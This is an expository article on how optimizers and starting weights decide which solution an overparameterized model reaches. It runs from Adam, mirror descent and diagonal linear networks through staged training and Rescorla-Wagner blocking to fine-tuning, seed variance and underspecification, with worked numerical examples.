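Wilson and colleagues used this result to build a data set on which a model trained with gradient descent classifies every new example correctly, while one trained with Adam predicts a positive label for all of them. Each example has a label of 1 or −1. One feature equals the label, and two more always equal 1. Each positive example also has one feature that occurs in no other example, and each negative example has five such features. If 60 of 100 training examples are positive, Adam gives all these features weights of size 0.25. A new example's unique features did not occur in training, so their weights are still zero, and the prediction is 0.25 × (label + 2), which is positive for both labels. Gradient descent gives the label feature a weight of about 0.97 and the constant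 features about 0.01 each, so the prediction has the same sign as the label.

The example is extreme by design and doesn't give a general ranking of the methods, because the part of the solution that the data leave undetermined can help or hurt depending on the problem. In simulations with 100 random data sets per setting, *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) confirmed that gradient descent reaches the minimum-norm solution and adaptive methods don't. In some of those settings, however, the adaptive methods were more accurate on new data, and gradient descent assigned every example to one class.

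Under Adam, as under plain gradient descent, the weights of identical features keep their initial difference, and the weight of a feature that never occurs doesn't change. Adam's rescaling of the gradient affects the result when a linear dependence involves features of different sizes or several features.

In the small example, (5/3, 5/3) is the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible. Not every optimizer minimises a quantity like this. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies steepest descent, a family of methods that take the best downhill step under a chosen measure of length. This family includes gradient descent and a version of the sign rule. For some measures of length, the end point depends on the step size, and even with infinitely small steps it isn't the solution closest to the start under that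 measure.

### Mirror descent and other distances

There is a family of methods for which "closest to the start" does hold. Mirror descent first translates the weights into other coordinates, takes an ordinary gradient step there, and translates back. The translation is the gradient ∇ψ of a strictly convex function ψ, so one step is

∇ψ(new w) = ∇ψ(w) − η × gradient.

The matching measure of distance is the Bregman divergence,

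D(w, w₀) = ψ(w) − ψ(w₀) − ∇ψ(w₀)·(w − w₀).

D measures how far ψ at w is above the plane that touches ψ at w₀. If ψ is half the squared length of w, the translation leaves w unchanged, the method is gradient descent, and D is half the squared ordinary distance between w and w₀.

Gunasekar and colleagues proved that if mirror descent reaches a perfect fit, it ends at the perfectly fitting weights with the smallest divergence D from the starting weights. This holds for any step size, with or without random batches. The argument is the same as for gradient descent, but applied to ∇ψ(w) instead of w. Every loss gradient lies in the row space, so the total change in ∇ψ(w) does too. This total change equals the gradient of D at the final weights. Because this gradient lies in the row space, it is perpendicular to every null-space direction, so moving toward another solution doesn't change D to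 first order. Since D is convex, no other solution has a smaller D.

The best-known alternative to squared length is the entropy function, ψ(w) = Σ(wᵢ log wᵢ − wᵢ), for positive weights. With this function, mirror descent takes its steps in the logarithms of the weights, so each step multiplies a weight by a factor instead of adding to it. Identical features get the same factor and therefore keep the ratio of their initial weights, whereas gradient descent keeps the difference. Starting from (0.3, 0.1) on the "Hong" and "Kong" item, gradient descent ends at (0.6, 0.4) and mirror descent with entropy ends at (0.75, 0.25).

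Under the constraint w1 + 2w2 = 5, training from (1, 1) leads to (1.35, 1.82), and training from (0.01, 0.01) leads to (0.16, 2.42). Each start gives the two features equal weight, and the starts differ only in scale, but the smaller one leads to a solution with nearly all the weight on the second feature.

Gunasekar and colleagues found that the theorem still holds with momentum if training starts at the minimum of ψ and the momentum is added in the translated coordinates. Adding momentum to the weights themselves can change which solution training reaches.

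### Training products of weights

An engineer can get the effects of mirror descent without choosing it. Suppose they write each weight as a square, w = u², and run ordinary gradient descent on u. With very small steps, u changes at a rate of −2u times the gradient for w. The rate of change of w is then −4w times that gradient, so log w changes at −4 times the gradient, which is mirror descent with entropy. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce a general condition under which the two methods coincide.

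A single square can't represent a negative weight, so theoretical work mostly uses w = u² − v². Both factors start at the same value, so every weight starts at zero regardless of that value. This model is called a diagonal linear network, because each feature has its own factors. Its predictions are still weighted sums of the features, so it can represent the same models as before, and only the training path differs.

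Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out where that path ends. Let α be the initial value of u². Among the weights that fit, training picks the ones that minimise

Σ [wᵢ arcsinh(wᵢ/2α) − √(wᵢ² + 4α²)].

This behaves like the sum of squared weights plus a constant when α is large, and like the sum of the weights' absolute values when α is small. The starting scale therefore has the same effect as choosing between two penalties, even though the training objective contains no penalty.

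They also treated longer chains, such as w = u³ − v³. Solving their formulas for w1 + 2w2 = 5, with α as the initial value of u² or u³, gives these final weights:

| Starting scale α | Two factors | Three factors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | (0.86, 2.07) |
| 0.01 | (0.155, 2.42) | (0.048, 2.48) |
| 0.0001 | (0.016, 2.49) | (0.0007, 2.50) |
| 0.000001 | (0.0016, 2.50) | (0.000008, 2.50) |

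For very large α, both columns approach (1, 2), the minimum-norm solution. For very small α, they approach (0, 2.5), the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The size of the initial weights matters for accuracy when only a few features are relevant. In the test problem of Woodworth and colleagues, the number of examples needed with a small initialization grows with the number of relevant features times the logarithm of the total number of features, whereas with a large initialization it grows with the total number. But training is slower from a small initialization, because the gradient vanishes where all factors are zero and it takes a long time to move away from that point.

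The result also depends on the relative sizes of the initial factors, which researchers call the shape of the start. With a large start, features whose factors begin larger receive more of the weight. Woodworth and colleagues show that this preference vanishes in the limit of small starts, where the criterion becomes the plain sum of the weights' absolute values. But when features are identical, every split of the total into nonnegative weights gives the same sum, and their formula implies that the shape determines the split at every scale. If the factors of "Hong" start twice as large as those of "Kong", the weights end at (0.8, 0.2), however small the start.

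The shape of the initialization can also differ between layers. In *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021) studied models in which each weight is a product of two factors, u times v, minus a second such product that makes the weight start at zero. The final solution depends on the initial value of u² + v², not on the product. Factors of 0.1 and 0.1 have the same product as factors of 0.01 and 1, but u² + v² is fifty times as large in the second case. In the example, the balanced start leads to (0.155, 2.42) and the unbalanced one to (0.81, 2.09). In the paper's simulations, with 100 examples, 1,000 features and five relevant ones, strongly unbalanced starts led to solutions near the minimum-norm solution or between the two extremes, even at very small scales.

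Small initial weights lead to sparse solutions in a way that depends on each feature having its own factors. Azulay and colleagues prove that a two-layer linear network in which every hidden unit receives every feature converges to the ordinary minimum-norm solution when its initial weights are vanishingly small.

### How small the start must be

The guarantee that Woodworth and colleagues gave for two factors asked for a starting scale exponentially small in the number of weights. For three or more factors, a far milder requirement was enough. Matt and Stöger (2025), in *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks*, replaced these guarantees with upper and lower bounds that match in how they depend on α. They assume that a single solution has the smallest sum of absolute values. For given data, the distance between that solution and the trained weights shrinks in proportion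 to

- α^(1−ϱ) with two factors,
- α with three or more.

The number ϱ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the data. Moving from the sparse solution along a null-space direction reduces the absolute weight on features that the solution uses and adds weight to features that it doesn't. ϱ is the largest possible reduction per unit added. In the example, a move along (2, −1) adds 2 to the unused first weight and takes 1 from the second, so ϱ is 0.5 and the error shrinks like the square root of α. The two-factor results in the table match this rate, since each hundredfold cut in α reduces the first weight about tenfold.

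Near-duplicate features require a much smaller starting scale. If the second feature is only 10% larger than the first, ϱ is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and cutting the error tenfold takes a starting scale 10¹¹ times smaller. No one would train from a scale that small, so in a two-factor model the split between two similar features will reflect the initial scale as well as the data.

Noise has a similar effect. Matt and Stöger ran tests with 60 random examples and 300 weights, five of them truly non-zero. Without noise, the error fell quickly as α shrank. With noise, the solution with the smallest sum of absolute weights used many more features, ϱ came close to 1, and the two-factor model improved only slowly. At a noise level of 3%, the two-factor model was still further from the true weights than the lasso-type solution, even at α = 10⁻⁷. Models with three or more factors matched the lasso-type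 solution's accuracy at considerably larger starting values of α.

*Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path* (Berthier, 2025) shows that when a diagonal network is trained from a small initialization, its whole training path stays close to the lasso solutions obtained by gradually reducing the penalty. Training time corresponds to the inverse of the penalty, as it does for gradient descent and ridge, so stopping earlier corresponds to a larger penalty. The match is exact if the lasso weights change monotonically as the penalty decreases, and approximate otherwise.

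The results above are for squared error. With the exponential loss, whose tail resembles that of the logistic loss, the initial scale stops mattering if training continues forever, because the weights grow without limit. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) shows how long this takes. For a large initial scale α, now measured on the individual factors, a model with D factors per weight keeps its large-start behaviour until the training loss has fallen to about exp(−αᴰ), up to a constant in the exponent. In the paper's simulations, some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses far below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so at any loss reached in practice the solution still depends on the initial scale.

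## What happens when training comes in stages?

Training often comes in stages. A company trains a model on a large general data set and later trains it again on a small specialised one. The initial weights of the second stage are then the result of the first, and the formula for gradient descent gives

**weights after stage 2 = part of the stage 1 weights that the stage 2 data leave undetermined + X₂⁺y₂**

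where X₂ and y₂ are the inputs and targets of stage 2. At convergence, stage 2 has overwritten every combination of weights that its own data determine and left the rest as it was.

Suppose training on an old news archive gives the word "Ulaanbaatar" a weight of 0.7, and the engineers then train the model on newer items that don't contain it. The weight stays at 0.7. The new items neither support nor contradict that value, and someone who had only those items couldn't explain it.

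Psychologists have studied this situation in animals and people for over fifty years, using a model that turns out to be linear.

### The Rescorla-Wagner model

In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns that a cue, such as a tone, predicts an outcome, such as food or a shock. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a theory of this process in 1972. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, list applications far from animal learning, including social psychology and colour aftereffects.

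In the model, each cue has an associative strength, and the animal's expectation on a trial is the sum of the strengths of the cues present. After the trial, the strength of every cue that was present changes by

learning rate × (outcome − summed strength of the cues present).

The strengths of absent cues don't change. If x records which cues are present, as ones and zeros, and w holds the strengths, then the expectation is x·w, and w changes by η(y − x·w)x, where y is the outcome and η is the learning rate. This is one step of gradient descent on the squared error of one example. Engineers know the same rule as least mean squares, as Gershman (2015) notes in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*. The documentation of pyndl, a software package for such models, derives the equivalence for the case where all cues share one learning rate.

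The original model also lets the strength of a conspicuous cue change faster than that of a faint one. The steps are then no longer multiples of the training input, much as with optimizers that rescale each weight. If the strength of cue A changes twice as fast as that of cue X and both start at zero, training them together to an outcome of 1 gives strengths of 2/3 and 1/3 instead of 1/2 each. Dawson (2008) cautions that although the model is formally equivalent to the perceptron, a simple neural network, the two can predict different results for the same conditioning experiment because their algorithms differ in detail.

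### Blocking

*The fate of redundant cues* (Jones and Pearce, 2014) describes the design of the best-known experiment on staged learning, by Leon Kamin. Rats first learned that a sound, A, signalled a shock. Then A and a visual cue, X, occurred together, followed by the same shock. A control group received only the second stage. Afterwards, X had much less effect on the behaviour of the rats that had already learned about A than on that of the control group. Psychologists call this blocking.

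As with "Hong" and "Kong", training on the pair fixes the sum of the two strengths but not their difference. Suppose stage 1 stops early, when A has reached a strength of 0.6. In stage 2, A and X always occur together with an outcome of 1. The two cues share the initial error of 0.4 equally, so training ends with A at 0.8 and X at 0.2. If both cues had started stage 2 at zero, the same trials would have brought each to 0.5. If stage 1 runs to completion, A starts stage 2 at 1, so no error remains and X stays at 0.

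Kamin also found that X did gain control over behaviour if the shock became stronger in stage 2. The model predicts this too. A starts stage 2 at 1 and the new outcome is 2, so the remaining error of 1 splits evenly between A and X, and X ends at 0.5.

Data from the two stages combined remove this ambiguity. Trials with A alone require A = 1, and trials with A and X together require A + X = 1, so X must be 0. A learner trained on a mix of both kinds of trial would reach these values from any starting point. The result depends on history only because the learner trains on stage 2 alone.

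The order of the stages therefore matters. If the trials with both cues come first, A and X each reach a strength of 0.5. Later trials with A alone raise A to 1 but leave X at 0.5, a value the pooled data rule out. The summed expectation for the pair also rises from 1, which was correct, to 1.5.

Gershman also describes a stranger case, overexpectation. If A and B have each been trained separately to a weight of 1, pairing both of them with a single outcome of 1 lowers each weight to 0.5. Rescorla observed a matching drop in responding, even though every second-stage trial delivered the outcome.

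### Where the strengths settle

At equilibrium, the average change in each strength over all trials is zero. Applying this condition to every cue gives the normal equations, with each type of trial weighted by its frequency. *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters* (Yuille, 2005) proves for a broad family of such rules that the average final strengths are unique if the matrix in these equations is invertible. The strengths keep fluctuating around these averages when outcomes are random. For example, if a cue always occurs alone and predicts the outcome 75% of the time, its strength typically fluctuates by about 0.1 around 0.75 at a learning rate of 0.1.

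Yuille also studies a variant that updates a cue's strength only on trials where that cue occurs without the other. If A is present on every trial, this rule leaves X's strength at its initial value, even when trials both with and without X make it possible to determine that strength from the data.

Danks (2003), in *Equilibria of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, connected these equilibria to a theory of how people judge causes. According to the theory, people compare how often the outcome occurs with and without a cue while all other cues stay the same. The theory makes a prediction only if at least one such comparison is possible and all the possible ones give the same value. *Dynamical Causal Learning*, by Danks, Griffiths and Tenenbaum, states the result that the Rescorla-Wagner model converges to this value exactly when the theory makes a prediction.

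Row space explains a good part of this. If two trials differ only in cue C, subtracting one input from the other leaves the vector that picks out C's strength, so that strength is determined. In the second stage of a blocking experiment, A never occurs without X, so no such comparison is possible, and the theory makes no prediction in exactly the case where the model's answer depends on its starting point. But a strength can also be determined without such a comparison. Three cues shown only in pairs (AB, BC and AC) never allow one, yet they determine all three strengths if the model has no constant background cue.

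One can find the final strengths without simulating the trials. *Studying associative learning without solving learning equations* (Ghirlanda, 2018) gives a method that covers the Rescorla-Wagner model and several rivals, and applies it to blocking experiments with similar cues and a shared context. In the terms used here, the final weights from a zero start are a sum of scaled training inputs, so one can solve for the scales instead of the weights. There is one equation per type of trial, and its coefficients are the overlaps (dot products) between trial types. For mixed trials, with scale a for A alone and b for A with X, the equations are a + b = 1 and a + 2b = 1. These give a = 1 and b = 0, so the strengths are again 1 and 0. After an earlier stage, the same method applies to the remaining error. In the partial blocking example, 2b = 0.4, so each cue gains 0.2.

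*Asymptotic values of solutions to a periodic linear difference equation* (Aguirre, 2026) extends this approach to training that repeats the same block of trials in a fixed order. If some combination of the scales has no effect on any prediction, the scales can then fail to settle and even grow without limit, although the predictions still converge.

In Aguirre's example, the outcome follows the cue pairs AY and BX but not AX and BY. Animals can learn this, but a sum of single-cue strengths can't represent it. AY and BX together contain the same four cues as AX and BY, so the predictions for each set of two pairs must add up to the same total, but the outcomes add up to 2 for the first set and 0 for the second. With a learning rate of 0.25, the predictions settle at 1/3 for AY, 1/2 for AX and BY, and 2/3 for BX. The gap between AY and BX comes from their places in the training order, and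 it vanishes as the learning rate shrinks.

Configural models solve such problems by giving combinations of cues their own representation. Adding a feature for a pair also means that more of the old associations can survive later training. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 1, and then occur together without the outcome. If the model has features only for A and B, both strengths fall to 0. If it also has a feature for the pair, starting at 0, training splits the error of 2 equally across the three features, and the strengths end at 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3. The prediction for the pair is then 0, but the prediction for A alone is still 1/3.

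In *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning*, Brudan, Eisenbarth and Glautier (2025) had 207 students predict an imaginary creature's reactions to foods. Extinguishing two cues together led to more recovery of the old response than extinguishing one alone. Configural models could account for this result, which the simple Rescorla-Wagner model could not, and they also fitted the whole data set better.

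### Starting strengths other than zero

Most simulations start every strength at zero. This makes sense for a rat that has never heard a particular tone, but a person asked whether an unfamiliar food causes stomach ache is more likely to be unsure than to expect no effect. Spicer, Wills and colleagues therefore let the starting strength vary in *Representing uncertainty in the Rescorla-Wagner model* (2021) and chose the value that best fitted people's ratings.

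In the blocking experiment, the standard Rescorla-Wagner model explained 71% of the variation in average ratings across cues. An older model did equally well, even though it has no competition between cues and so can't produce blocking. Fitting the starting strength to the data raised these figures to nearly 100% for Rescorla-Wagner and 93% for the older model. The best starting strength for Rescorla-Wagner was 0.43, close to the middle of the range from 0 to 1.

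In the redundancy effect, people see four types of trial: A, AX and BY are followed by stomach ache, and CY is not. Afterwards they rate X as a more likely cause than Y, the opposite of what the standard model predicts. Letting the starting strength vary raised the explained variation from 83% to 96%, with a best value of 0.62. The same change barely helped the older model (62% to 63%), so the improvement is unlikely to come merely from having an extra number to adjust.

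It would be easy to conclude that X keeps its starting strength because the data leave it undetermined, but they don't. A must be 1 and A + X must be 1, so X must be 0. The four types of trial do leave one direction free among the five cues, but it involves only B, C and Y. With a learning rate of 0.1 and one trial of each type per round, in the order above, the model gives:

| Starting strength | X after 20 rounds | Y after 20 rounds | X in the limit | Y in the limit |
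|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 |

A higher starting value permanently lowers Y, through the free direction. It also raises X, but only until training slowly corrects it. After enough training X would fall below Y again, so the model reproduces the redundancy effect only while learning is incomplete. The undetermined part of the strengths and slow convergence both contribute to the effect, and their contributions are hard to separate using final ratings alone.

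Spicer and colleagues also fitted an earlier experiment in which either 25% or 75% of all trials ended in stomach ache. The best-fitting starting strengths were 0.39 and 0.51, respectively, which fits the idea that they represent a general expectation about new foods. But people need some trials to learn how common the outcome is, so the fitted starting strength partly reflects what they learned during training.

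Rats show the redundancy effect too. Jones and Pearce trained 24 rats with sucrose as the outcome and doubled the number of AX trials so that X and Y occurred equally often. Over two tests, the rats still responded more to X than to Y. It is harder to defend the idea that a new tone starts at an intermediate strength for a rat, and Jones and Pearce suggest that attention and each cue's own history with the outcome matter instead.

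### Revising cues that are absent

Reversing the order of the blocking stages produces backward blocking in people, an effect the Rescorla-Wagner model doesn't predict. After seeing A and X together with the outcome, and then A alone with the outcome, people lower their rating of X, even though X was absent from the later trials.

The Kalman filter, a standard tool of engineering, offers an explanation. It keeps an estimate of each strength and also a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain the estimates are and how their errors are related. The learning rate becomes a vector k, computed afresh on each trial:

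k = Σx / (x·Σx + v),

where Σ is the covariance matrix before the trial and v is the variance of the noise in the outcomes. The strengths change by k times the prediction error, and Σ shrinks by kxᵀΣ. If strengths can drift over time, the filter also adds a little variance before each trial.

In an example with no noise or drift, two strengths start at 0, each with a variance of 1. One trial with both cues and an outcome of 1 moves the strengths to (0.5, 0.5), as before. The variance of their sum drops to zero, while the variance of their difference doesn't change, so the filter stores which direction is still undetermined. On a later trial with A alone and an outcome of 1, k is (1, −1) and the error is 0.5, so A rises to 1 and X falls to 0. Their sum, which the earlier trial fixed, stays at 1.

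| Training | Rescorla-Wagner (A, X) | Kalman filter (A, X) |
|---|---|---|
| A and X together, outcome 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| A alone, outcome 1; then together, outcome 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Together, outcome 1; then A alone, outcome 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Together, outcome 1; then A alone, outcome 0 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) |

Without drift, the filter's estimate is the Bayesian posterior mean given all trials so far, regardless of their order. This is the same estimate it would get by fitting all the trials together, but it doesn't need to store them. With drift, recent trials count more, so order matters.

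The last row of the table matches experiments, cited by Gershman, in which extinguishing one cue of a trained pair increased responding to the other. His simulations with the filter reproduce both this effect and the recovery of a blocked cue after the cue that blocked it is extinguished.

The filter also explains why animals learn more slowly about a cue that they have often met without any outcome. Such trials produce no error, so they change nothing in the Rescorla-Wagner model, but in the filter they reduce uncertainty about the cue, so later trials change its strength less. With a noise variance of 1, the first rewarded trial raises the strength of a new cue by 0.5, but by only 0.17 if four unrewarded trials came first.

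A simpler fix is to keep the old rule but give absent cues a negative learning rate. If that rate is half the size of the ordinary one, backward blocking lowers X's weight from 0.5 to 0.25. Danks and colleagues show that a version of this rule also reproduces the gradual change in people's causal ratings over trials, but they object that it has no statistical justification and sometimes moves away from the best fit.

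For a model with a million weights, the filter needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries. Large neural networks are therefore trained with rules much closer to Rescorla and Wagner's, so what they learn also depends on the order of training.

### Fine-tuning a pretrained network

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller data set. The formula at the start of this section fully describes fine-tuning for a linear model. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyzed fine-tuning in a linear model with two layers. The inner layer is a matrix B that turns the input x into a hidden representation Bx. The outer layer is a weight vector v, called the head, that turns Bx into the prediction v·Bx. Pretraining supplies B, while the head starts at zero or at random.

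The gradient for each row of B is a sum of scaled training inputs, as in a one-layer model, so Bu never changes during fine-tuning if u is orthogonal to every fine-tuning input. The representation of inputs in the span of the fine-tuning data does change, and the head adapts to that change. But the same head also acts on Bu, so predictions for u can go wrong even though its representation is unchanged.

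For example, suppose the correct rule is 2x1 + 2x2, the pretrained representation is the single number x1 + x2, and the head starts at zero. The fine-tuning data contain only the input (1, 0), with a target of 2. Gradient descent with very small steps raises the head to 1.25 and changes the representation to 1.60x1 + x2. The prediction for (1, 0) is now correct, but the prediction for (0, 1) is 1.25 instead of 2. Training only the head (linear probing) gives a head of 2 and correct predictions for both inputs. Fine-tuning from that point changes nothing, because no error remains.

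Kumar and colleagues prove a general version. If the pretrained representation is good enough and the new inputs extend well beyond the span of the fine-tuning data, then fine-tuning from a random or zero head does worse than linear probing on those inputs throughout training, so early stopping can't close the gap. They proposed training the head first and then the whole network.

They tested the three methods on image classifiers that were common in 2022, mostly ResNet-50 networks, with six training sets and ten test sets from different sources. In one case, the network learned to recognise bears from images of black bears and sloth bears, then had to classify brown bears and polar bears.

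| Method | Average accuracy, same source | Average accuracy, different source |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifted test sets, all except the two that closely resembled the training data. Even when the researchers used the shifted test sets to choose the stopping point and step size, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. With a weaker pretrained network, fine-tuning did better on the shifted bears and other animals too, by 71% to 66%, as the theory allows.

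The accuracy results are strong, but the evidence for the mechanism is weaker. In the linear model, fine-tuning doesn't move the representation of an input at right angles to the fine-tuning data. In the real network, it moved the representations of familiar kinds of animal by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of unfamiliar kinds by 0.0167. The familiar kinds moved more, as predicted, but the unfamiliar kinds moved almost 90% as far. Photographs of polar bears and black bears share many directions, so they aren't at right angles, and in a nonlinear network a change made for one input can alter the response to another even when the two are. Training the head first reduced both movements about twentyfold, to 0.0011 and 0.0009, which supports the claim that a poor initial head causes much of the change.

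In concurrent work cited by Kumar and colleagues, Wortsman and colleagues combined a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning, which also eased the conflict between the two kinds of accuracy. In a one-layer linear model, averaging the two sets of weights would halve every change that fine-tuning made and leave the undetermined part unchanged from pretraining.

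## When do undetermined weights change a model's predictions?

Undetermined weights affect a prediction only when the new input points partly into the null space. Gradient descent from initial weights w₀ ends at X⁺y plus the undetermined part of w₀. Split a new input x in the same way, into a part x_R in the row space and a part x_N in the null space. The two spaces are at right angles, so the cross terms are zero and the prediction is

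**x·w = x_R·X⁺y + x_N·w₀**

The data determine the first term. The second multiplies part of the new input by weights that training never changed. It is zero for every w₀ exactly when x_N is zero, meaning x lies in the row space. This is the earlier condition for the data to determine c·w, with c = x.

The two models trained earlier on an item with "Hong" and "Kong" started at (0, 0) and (3, −1) and ended at (0.5, 0.5) and (2.5, −1.5). An item with only "Hong" is the input (1, 0), which splits into (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The first part contributes 0.5 to both models' predictions. The second part's contribution depends only on the starting weights, so it is 0 for the first model and 0.5 × 3 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 2 for the second.

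| New item | Start at (0, 0) | Start at (3, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both words | 1 | 1 |
| Both words, each counted twice | 2 | 2 |
| Only "Hong" | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Only "Kong" | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Both models have zero training error. They also agree on the second row, although no training item had counts of 2, because (2, 2) is a multiple of a training input. But if the target is a yes-or-no label, their prediction of 2 is wrong, and every run makes the same mistake because they all fit a weighted sum.

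### The variance between seeds

Suppose the seed draws each initial weight independently, with mean zero and variance s². The second term adds up these weights, each multiplied by one entry of x_N. Multiplying a random number by a constant multiplies its variance by the constant's square, and the variances of independent numbers add, so

**variance between seeds = s² × squared length of x_N**

For an item with only "Hong", the squared length of x_N is 0.5, so with s = 1 the prediction has a standard deviation of √0.5 ≈ 0.71 across seeds.

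Neal and colleagues prove this formula for a model with N weights and s² = 1/N, and add a second term for noise in the targets. Adding training items that contain both words shrinks only the noise term. With 100 such items and noise of typical size 0.1, the noise gives the "Hong"-only prediction a standard deviation of 0.005. With 10,000 items this falls to 0.0005, while the contribution from the seed stays at 0.71.

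A seed's deviations on two inputs x and z are also related, with covariance s² times x_N·z_N. All "Hong"-only items have the same null-space part, so a seed that makes the prediction too high for one makes it too high by the same amount for all of them, and averaging over a large test set of such items won't cancel the error. The same seed makes predictions for "Kong"-only items too low by that amount.

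### Separating the seed from the sample

Seed variance has a rival, because a model would also come out differently if its developers had happened to collect other training examples. In 2018, Neal and colleagues separated the two in neural networks. Textbooks taught that larger models have higher variance, yet wider networks kept getting more accurate. The total variance of a prediction is the sum of two quantities:

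- the variance between seeds on one training set, averaged over training sets
- the variance between training sets of the prediction averaged over seeds

One study trained 100 networks with one hidden layer at each width, one for each combination of 10 training sets and 10 seeds, without weight decay. On two standard datasets of small photographs, once the networks had more than enough weights to fit the data, the variance due to the seed fell steadily as width grew. The variance due to the training sample rose slowly and then levelled off.

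Part of the explanation is how they initialized the networks. The software gave wider networks smaller initial weights, with a variance inversely proportional to the width. Their theorem about the decline uses a similar rule, s² = 1/N, and assumes that training doesn't change the weights along a fixed set of directions. The seed variance is then at most a constant times L²/N, where L bounds how fast the prediction changes with the weights. In a linear model, L is the length of the input. If every added weight comes with a new feature of typical size 1, L² grows in proportion to N and the bound no longer falls as N grows. The experiments also measured variance on ordinary test data, where the effect of undetermined weights is easiest to miss.

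### Why ordinary test data can hide the effect

Ordinary test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs, so few test inputs have any null-space part if the training set is large. To see why, suppose n training inputs and one test input are drawn independently from the same source. Call an input isolated if it is not a linear combination of the other n inputs. The isolated inputs are linearly independent, so with p features there are at most p of them. The test input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 inputs, so the chance that it is isolated, and therefore outside the row space of the training inputs, is at most p/(n + 1).

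With 1,000 features and a million examples, undetermined weights can change the prediction for at most one test input in a thousand on average. Wrong predictions on so few inputs barely change the average error. With more features than examples, the limit on this fraction is above 1, so it rules nothing out. Undetermined weights can then affect enough predictions for an ordinary test set to reveal the problem.

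Undetermined weights can change a model's prediction when an input breaks a correlation in the training data. Every null-space vector h corresponds to an exact relationship among the features, x·h = 0, that holds for all training inputs. In the running example, the "Hong" and "Kong" features are always equal. A new input x has a nonzero null-space part x_N exactly when it violates at least one of these relationships, because x·x_N is the squared length of x_N. A tester should therefore look for items that contain only one of the two words, even if such items are rare in the original source.

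In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran a test of this kind on a real language task. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final classifier. On ordinary test data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

In the training data, when a second sentence reuses the words of the first, the first usually implies the second. The researchers therefore tested pairs in which the subject and object trade places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%. This case is only roughly like "Hong" and "Kong", because shared words and implication don't go together in every training example. It is closer to near dependence,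 and BERT also isn't linear in its weights.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave the general problem its current name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They introduce the idea with a system of linear equations that has fewer equations than unknowns. They retrained models with small arbitrary changes, usually a new seed, confirmed that held-out accuracy stayed the same, and then tested the models on data chosen to stress a behaviour that matters in practice.

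In one introductory example, D'Amour and colleagues simulate an epidemic in which a disease spreads at rate β per day and people stay infectious for D days. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give growth of 0.2 per day. Under the standard equations, the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 30% in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model by gradient descent and found that the initial value of D determined the forecast.

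Another example is a linear model that predicts eye pressure from genetic variants. Many variants are almost collinear, so researchers commonly keep one from each correlated cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 of these predictive scores, choosing different variants from the clusters. The scores performed about equally well on British participants, like those in the training set, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135, so picking the best score on British data would have done little to improve predictions for non-British participants. The arbitrary choice here was which variants to keep, not the initial weights.

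For deep networks, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet. Only the seed differed.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Strongly pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |

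Accuracy on ordinary images didn't reliably predict accuracy on the corrupted ones. The experiment shows that the seed matters more under these shifts, but leftover initial weights may not be the reason, since in a deep network the seed also changes how training proceeds.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, showed a limit to such findings. Across 60,000 training runs on small photographs, some seeds beat others by more than a percentage point on the test set, but mostly by luck. When Jordan split the test set in two, the best quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited test data would have a standard deviation of 0.033 points across runs. On ordinary data, then, anyone who retrains a converged classifier many times and keeps the best seed is mostly fitting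 the test set.

Shifted data were the exception. Across 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, Jordan estimated a standard deviation of 0.034 points on the ordinary images, 0.071 on a second collection meant to match them, and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. Jordan calls the cause unknown. A linear model would behave this way if the shifted inputs shared a null-space direction, because a seed's errors would then add up instead of cancelling, but nobody has shown that this happens in the networks.

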